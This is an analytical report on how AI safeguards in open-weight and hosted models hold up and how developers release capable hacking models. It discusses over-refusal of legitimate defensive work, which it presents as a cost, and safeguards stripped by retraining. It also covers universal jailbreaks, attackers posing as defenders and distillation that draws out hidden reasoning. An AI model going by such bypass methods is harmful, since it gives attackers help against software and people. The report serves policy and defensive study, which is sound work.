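Anthropic has a commercial interest in hosted access, which is a reason to read these cases with care. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the report came two days after one of the company's researchers announced he was resigning over safety. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents, so outsiders can't check its judgement that the research was worrying. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Its admissions about the weaknesses of its own controls, such as how quickly the operator returned, are easier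 to believe than its assessment that its weaker models gave little help.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The figure covers breaches of all its rules, including those on where people may use Claude. Users appealed 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about a tenth of those appealed. A mistaken ban can be undone too, though the customer loses access in the meantime.

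### How long safeguards last in open-weight models

People often alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing dangerous requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, so the counts measure how popular the practice is, not how many safeguards have failed. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such an altered version.

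Some models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone alters them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

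CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, got a more mixed result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. SaferAI's result of zero therefore seems to depend partly on how testers worded the tasks. CAISI tested the model using only prompts, without altering the weights, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

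Safeguards on closed models also fail. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. Google and xAI can still strengthen the safeguards for all their users, but Z.ai can do so only on its own service.

Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone able to retrain a model, open or closed, can undo its safeguards with enough retraining. Developers of open-weight models can therefore realistically aim only to make this require so many resources that most people give up. By that measure, progress has been poor for safeguards added after a model has learned the dangerous material. According to Casper (2025), *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given that November, the best of these safeguards survived a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one small adjustment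 of the weights, and a few hundred steps take little compute.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

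Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list of warning words, and this search cleared more than 90 percent of the documents. A small AI model then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training data.

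The filtered models did badly on a test of weapons-related biological knowledge but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. A government laboratory could afford to retrain on far more, so filtering is better at stopping opportunists than at stopping such a laboratory.

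The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand an attack that combined supplied documents with retraining. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

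Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report in their review that it seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they remove a narrow topic or try to change a general tendency such as toxicity. One attempt to filter gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology, because attacking a computer takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Filtering therefore looks most promising in biology, where the harm could be greatest and a remedy could take longest. It currently offers much less protection against the software attacks that made governments worry about GLM-5.2.

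A possible alternative is *modular training*, which Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on. It aims to confine certain knowledge to a separable part of the model, which the developer could remove before publishing the rest. This would avoid training two models, one for vetted biologists and one for everybody else. Like filtering, it would have to be tested against retraining, since removing the part protects nobody if a little retraining can replace it.

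### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would retrain the model and tried to find out how dangerous they could make it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company delayed the release for more testing and trained the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI's researchers concentrated on biology and hacking, and reported that even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published the weights.

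The exercise tested the right thing, although it did not make gpt-oss any harder to alter, and hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. An ordinary safety test shows how a model behaves as its developer built it, which is of limited use when anyone can alter the model. A worst-case test estimates how much the release would help a capable attacker, but the estimate is only as good as the company's staff are at imitating one.

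Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI applied its own standard without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with existing ones makes the standard a "moving target". If each new model is 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available, every developer can truthfully call the difference small, yet the danger doubles after fifteen releases. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

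A worst-case test can also go out of date as people find better ways to train the same weights. Z.ai made its next model, GLM-5.3, solely by further training GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted safety tests before publishing it. Anyone with enough money and skill could have started from the same GLM-5.2 weights, which had been public since June. Publishing a model therefore gives others a starting point for stronger ones, whose abilities may not be known when the original is published.

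### When a permanent release does little harm

Supporters of open weights reply that permanence is harmless in itself. Nobody can recall a published textbook either, and most models on Hugging Face are no more dangerous than a textbook. Irreversibility matters only if the model lets people do serious harm that they could not have done without it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to start by naming a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails. That person must then assess how large the threat would be without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it. Both answers are needed to estimate the marginal risk. The last steps are to ask how easily society could defend itself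 against that risk and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing misuse studies often left out some of these steps. For instance, a study that shows a model giving instructions for a crime reveals little about marginal risk if a search engine gives the same instructions.

Assessing marginal risk does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for non-consensual sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper explains that offenders prefer them because they run offline, where no company can detect the crime. This harm is already documented, and nobody can recall the models used to cause it.

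Their judgement about software flaws was reasonable in 2024 but would be hard to defend now. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from four months earlier. A release is permanent, but the estimate of marginal risk behind it can be out of date within two years. Developers should therefore allow for later improvements in tools and training, especially when a model would be the first of its kind that anyone can download, because the developer of the second can make a much better case that its release changes little.

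Withholding weights also hinders safety research, which this comparison of risks leaves out. AISI does some of its safety research on open-weight models because the work requires direct access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could examine how filtering training data changes what a model learns. Research on making safeguards last also depends on models that researchers are free to attack.

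Even models without safeguards have legitimate uses. An NPR article published by WXXI News quotes specialists who say that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks and that security researchers already find them helpful. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, told NPR that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". He, too, warns of irreversible harm, since a society might find it as hard to take power back from a few companies as to recall a published model. His argument is a good reason not to let those companies alone decide which models are too dangerous to publish, but it doesn't show that everyone should have a model that can help start an epidemic.

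### Tiered release

A developer can widen access to a model in steps instead of keeping it hosted forever or publishing it at once. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for publication as models become more capable. A weak model could be published immediately. A stronger one would need evidence that its safeguards work or that society can cope with its misuse, and the weights of the most dangerous models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing before release would fit this scheme, and so would much of what the July letter's signatories want, since most open models would pass.

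The tiers differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of access | Can the developer withdraw or repair the model? | Can it see how people use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for vetted users or the public | Yes | Mostly, unless it has agreed not to keep the data |
| Split, with some of the model hosted and the rest published | Partly, while nobody can rebuild the hosted part | Partly |
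| Weights given to approved holders | Only if every holder cooperates | Only what the holders report |
| Weights published | No | No |

Under the split arrangement, outsiders could study and adapt much of a model but would still need the developer's servers to run it. Casper describes the arrangement as an open research problem because developers don't yet know how to make it secure, efficient and competitive.

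Giving the weights only to approved holders is risky because, even with a hundred of them, one careless holder is enough to leak a copy. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy on a public forum. Hosted access for vetted users avoids this problem, so it should usually be the first step for a model that might be dangerous.

Z.ai tried a short version of tiered release with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it held back the weights and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After a two-week evaluation it published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Two weeks is long enough to discover an obvious problem but too short for most organisations to fix the flaws the model might find, since the median time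 to fix flaws in Verizon's study was 43 days. Even so, delaying release on security grounds was a real change for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

A tiered release only delays publication of the weights unless results from the waiting period could lead the developer to wait longer or cancel the release. Developers therefore need to decide beforehand which results would stop them, and have someone else check.

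Tiers also restrain only the developers who adopt them. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June 2026, officials in Washington were still debating how Anthropic should release two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when GLM-5.2 was already free to download. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best American models, so the debate still had a purpose. How much a careful developer can achieve by waiting depends on how soon a less careful one publishes an equally capable model.

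## How long a capability can be kept from attackers

Withholding a model slows attackers only until they can get an equally good one. In the extension of Anderson's model, λ falls to 1 at that point. Attackers can wait for another developer to publish an equivalent model, train their own on the outputs of a hosted one, steal the weights, or discover for themselves what the developer was hiding. The length of the delay depends on the attacker. An intelligence service may be able to steal a model soon after its developer finishes training it, while an amateur has to wait until an equivalent model is available to download.

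### The lag of open-weight models

Researchers have measured imitation better than any other route. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch used an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. This test favors open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required an open model to score higher than the one it was catching up with.

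The true gap may be larger. Epoch points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect. It's unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months and narrowing, while Epoch's average had grown slightly from the three months it reported for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

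AISI found in July 2026 that the gap in hacking had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks on their own, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no defenders, and AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

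By October, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. A month later, in the foreword to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, two Republican committee chairmen wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The chairmen and Epoch may both be right, because a model can catch up in one skill while still lagging on the average of many. A developer who plans around the average lag may therefore be unprepared when the most dangerous skill arrives early.

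Price and hardware also affect who can use an open-weight model. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open-weight model. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with frontier models within a year. So a capability may reach people who can rent servers after about half a year, and people with a powerful home computer some months later.

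### Distillation

Some of the imitators' speed may come from copying. Distilling a hosted model requires its answers to a huge number of questions, but not its weights. The model's written reasoning is especially useful for distillation, so companies try to hide it.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic counted almost 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude and also named Alibaba, according to a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). The House chairmen wrote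 that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained the improvement in Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Moonshot's denial concerns the cause of its gains, so it could be true even if people connected with the company collected Claude's answers. The count of 200 million measures traffic that Anthropic considered suspicious and doesn't show how much any model learned from it.

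If distillation matters a lot, blocking it should make the lag grow. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. But the American government tightened its chip controls a month later, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown. Copiers can also switch to copying other models. A person told Reuters that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences.

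Distillation probably spreads some dangerous abilities more easily than others. If a hosted model refuses to explain how to modify a virus, someone distilling it has no explanation to train on. Hacking depends much more on general programming and reasoning skill, which the model demonstrates whenever it helps a customer with ordinary code.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once, possibly before its developer has released it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identifies 38 ways a thief could attack, including bribing an employee, exploiting a software flaw and tampering with hardware before delivery. It also describes five levels of attacker and what a developer would need to resist each. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The third is a group of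 about ten professionals with several months and $1 million. The strongest is a state that assigns a thousand experts to one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND's researchers concluded that no developer could yet protect its weights against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. They did not estimate how often theft succeeds or how long it takes, so their work gives no figure to compare with the four months for imitation. A developer can still use it to specify which attackers its secrecy is meant to stop. A company that can resist criminal gangs but not intelligence services should assume that a determined state could have its model.

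The size of a model's weights gives the developer some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the only way out is a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, copying the model takes more than nine days, during which somebody may notice. The limit works even against a thief who knows about it, so it is better protection than a secret procedure. It doesn't stop an employee who can copy the weights to a disk and carry it out of the building.

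A thief also has reasons to keep the model private. A government that has stolen a rival's best model would lose its advantage and reveal the theft if it published the weights. Theft can therefore give one powerful attacker the capability early while almost everyone else still has to wait.

### When someone else finds the same flaw

A developer's secret may also be a flaw, in its own model or in other people's software. That secrecy ends when somebody else finds the flaw. Two 2017 studies measured how often this happens with software and got very different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, analyzed records of flaws that a private group had kept secret for its own use. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, looked for repeated reports of the same flaw in the records of widely used products.

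| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200, held secretly | More than 4,300, reported to developers |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second person reports it |
| Rediscovered within 90 days | Less than 1% | 20% (Android only) |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 6% | 15–20% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers could observe different discoveries. Ablon and Bogart could not tell whether a foreign intelligence service had also found one of the private group's flaws and kept quiet, so their figure underestimates how often someone else finds the same flaw. Herr and colleagues could count a flaw found twice because both finders reported it to the same developer.

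The flaws themselves also differed. Many researchers search browsers and phones for flaws in the hope of a bounty, often with similar automatic tools. Every flaw in the records of Herr and colleagues had been found and reported at least once, which suggests it wasn't especially hard to find. A group that wants to use its flaws for years has reason to prefer obscure ones. The flaws in the RAND study lasted almost seven years on average.

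The rediscovery rate for a flaw found by AI probably changes over time. While only one company has a model that can find it, the flaw resembles those in the private collection. Once an open-weight model is equally good, thousands of people can run the same search on the same code, and rediscovery may become more common than it ever was for browsers. A developer that finds a thousand flaws with an unreleased model shouldn't rely on the 6 percent figure after open-weight models catch up.

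### One release is enough

Secrecy about a capability lasts only as long as every developer who has it stays silent. If each of *n* developers independently decides to publish with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten developers and a 10 percent chance for each, the result is about 65 percent. With twenty, it is 88 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even if all the developers mean well. Suppose each developer estimates whether publishing a model would do more good than harm, and their estimates contain honest errors. The developer with the most optimistic error will publish, even if the average estimate is that publishing would be harmful. With more developers, the most optimistic error is likely to be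 larger.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers read the same research, face the same governments and watch each other's releases. If they always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 10 percent however many developers there were. But a company that trails the leaders may publish its weights because the leaders won't, since free models are a good way to win customers from them. If exactly one of the ten always published, and each was equally likely to be that one, *p* would still be 10 percent but a release would be certain.

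The formula also uses the same *p* for every developer. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of publishing and the tenth has a 90 percent chance. The average is still about 10 percent, but the chance of a release rises to 91 percent. The caution of the nine makes little difference unless they can persuade the tenth not to publish. This example is closer to the situation in 2026, when some companies published most of their models and others never published their best.

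Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position give weight to the others' judgement, for instance by following the majority. A developer who thinks its model is safe to publish should ask why others with similar models have held back. Their reasons may be commercial, though, which would make their restraint weaker evidence of danger. The curse can also lead to too much secrecy. If any one of ten officials could veto a harmless release, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 65 percent of the time.

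### What happened with GPT-2

A delay can end when the developer releases the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November.

By then a replica was already public. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built one and planned to release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI's secrecy had therefore lasted about six months, of which Leahy's restraint accounted for about two at most.

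OpenAI said when it released the full model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers had used the smaller versions to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. The large amounts of fake text that people feared had not appeared, either because the danger was small or because few people yet knew how to use such models. It is unclear which, so the episode doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm. Even with a clear lead, OpenAI could not keep a model of that size to itself for a year. A frontier model now costs far more to train, so students can no longer replicate one, but well-funded companies can.

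### Washington and the Chinese models

American officials spent much of 2026 looking for a way to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models without banning them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By July officials were considering regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

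In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The House chairmen wanted to go further by banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

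These proposals mainly address American dependence on Chinese suppliers and possible hidden behaviour in their models. They would do almost nothing to keep the models from attackers, because attackers don't follow procurement rules. According to the chairmen, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have prevented that. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. A broad ban could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach that summer, according to The Next Web.

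A government has more influence before a model exists. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One such point is computing power. On November 19 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

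Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the frontier moves steadily and a developer is four months behind on the day of each release, its average lag is seven months with releases every six months and ten months with releases every twelve. Losing that access could therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. It would add less to the lag of open-weight models as a whole, because other developers publish models between Moonshot's releases.

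The rule also has limits. VOA reported that Z.ai and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether such systems could sustain long training runs. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late, and one source expected the restrictions to delay it until 2027. But the company had already planned it for November, so the new rule can't explain the whole delay.

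At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The chip rule was in force, some data centres had until February 17 to get permission to continue their services, and the disclosure plan was still under discussion.

### What a few months can buy

A temporary delay can still be useful. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so keeping that ability scarce would require ever more intrusive controls. She suggested that governments instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare society for it. AISI similarly describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders.

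To prepare defences against hacking, a developer must recognise what its model can do and tell defenders, who then need a model of similar strength to search the most important software for flaws. Maintainers have to write the patches and users have to install them. At the speeds given earlier, a serious patch takes two weeks and an organisation takes a median of 43 days to fix a flaw. Together these take about two months, which leaves about two months of a four-month buffer for the search. The plan is feasible for a company that fixes its own code, but half of organisations take longer than 43 days to fix a flaw.

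At the 2026 pace of about three patches a day, open-source maintainers would need about four years to clear the November backlog of Anthropic's reports, even if no new ones arrived. To clear it in four months, they would have to patch about 37 a day. More money for maintainers would therefore help these projects more than a slightly longer delay.

Maintainers also need to change how they publish fixes, since open-source fixes are often visible before users receive them. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Projects could use the buffer to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it, so that attackers have less time to exploit later fixes.

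Some defenders can't move fast enough to use the time before attackers get a capability, whatever the developers do. Henry Papadatos, who heads SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hospitals therefore depend on their software suppliers and hosting companies to use that time for them.

In biology, a buffer of four to seven months is long enough to update DNA screening or buy masks, but not to vaccinate a population or refit buildings with better ventilation. The slower work has to begin before any model has the dangerous ability, based on a forecast that may be wrong. If it is wrong, better ventilation would still help against ordinary diseases.

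Buffers can also come too close together for defenders to keep up. Suppose that AI makes a large jump in hacking ability every six months, that attackers get each new ability six months after it appears, and that defenders need eight months to prepare for each jump and can handle only one at a time. Defenders are ready for the first jump two months after attackers get it, for the second four months after, and for the third six months after. They fall further behind the attackers with every jump, even though the attackers are always at least six months behind the frontier.

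## Giving defenders access before everyone else

When a developer can delay attackers by only a few months, it matters who can use the model during those months. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders a head start in 2026. Each vetted some defenders, gave them a model with more hacking ability or fewer restrictions than the public version, and extended access to more people as the year went on.

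### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, despite its developers' audits. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

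Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It donated another $4 million to open-source security organisations.

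In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because an attacker who broke into a poorly secured partner could use the model.

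Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It also admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model that blocks security work an attacker could also use, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls that month to block both models after reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5. The reported weakness in the public version therefore also affected the version meant for vetted defenders.

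In August, Anthropic began giving more customers the results of Mythos 5's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an exploit. This makes misuse harder, though a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source project, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

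On October 6, Anthropic reorganised its vetting into three levels and began letting individual researchers apply for access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Two days |
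| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must carry out background checks on its staff and give evidence of its expertise, such as testers' professional certificates. Anthropic and the American government together review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members are moving to that level. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse.

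### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI had begun vetting individuals in February 2026, allowing people who proved their identity to use its existing models with fewer refusals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for users who passed further checks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria that would admit thousands of individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. But OpenAI still decided who got access, and Willison (2026) pointed out that its best security tools required a separate application.

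An example from May in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed. A user asks for a demonstration attack on a flaw that is already public, which a defender might need to check that a patch works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website.

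By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual filters, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. Under Daybreak Blue it completed only 2.0 percent, because the model was still trained to refuse such requests even without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. The test covered attack work, so it doesn't show how often Daybreak Blue refuses more routine defensive tasks.

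OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue members were to get access next. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

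On November 5, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, initially for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI said it beat Astra on most security tasks even when Astra did not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, whereas GPT‑6 Cyber gave vetted defenders a more skilled model as well as fewer refusals.

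OpenAI has had some success in getting flaws fixed. Its *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 possible issues in 65 open-source projects, for which the programme produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, equal to about 24 percent of the issues. That is twice the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November, but the two shares aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's total includes unconfirmed findings. OpenAI's method suits overworked maintainers because experts at the security firm Trail of Bits help check each finding and test a fix, so volunteers receive a proposed repair along with the problem.

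### Telling defenders from attackers

These programmes vet people because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A defender testing a patch may need the same exploit as a thief. CNA reported that in recent breaches, attackers had tricked models into treating their requests as defensive work. Developers have responded with cautious filters, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were often refused.

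Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly block defenders if attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers and the rest from defenders, and a filter blocks 90 percent of the attackers' requests and 5 percent of the defenders'. It blocks nine requests from attackers and about 50 from defenders. Removing the filter would let through five or six more requests from defenders for each additional one from an attacker, but that would do more harm than good if one attack could shut down a hospital.

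Vetting changes these numbers. If only one in 10,000 requests from approved users is malicious, removing the same filter for them unblocks about 500 legitimate requests and at most one malicious one. A developer could reasonably accept that for most security work. How much vetting helps depends on how well it keeps attackers out, and neither company has published figures on this.

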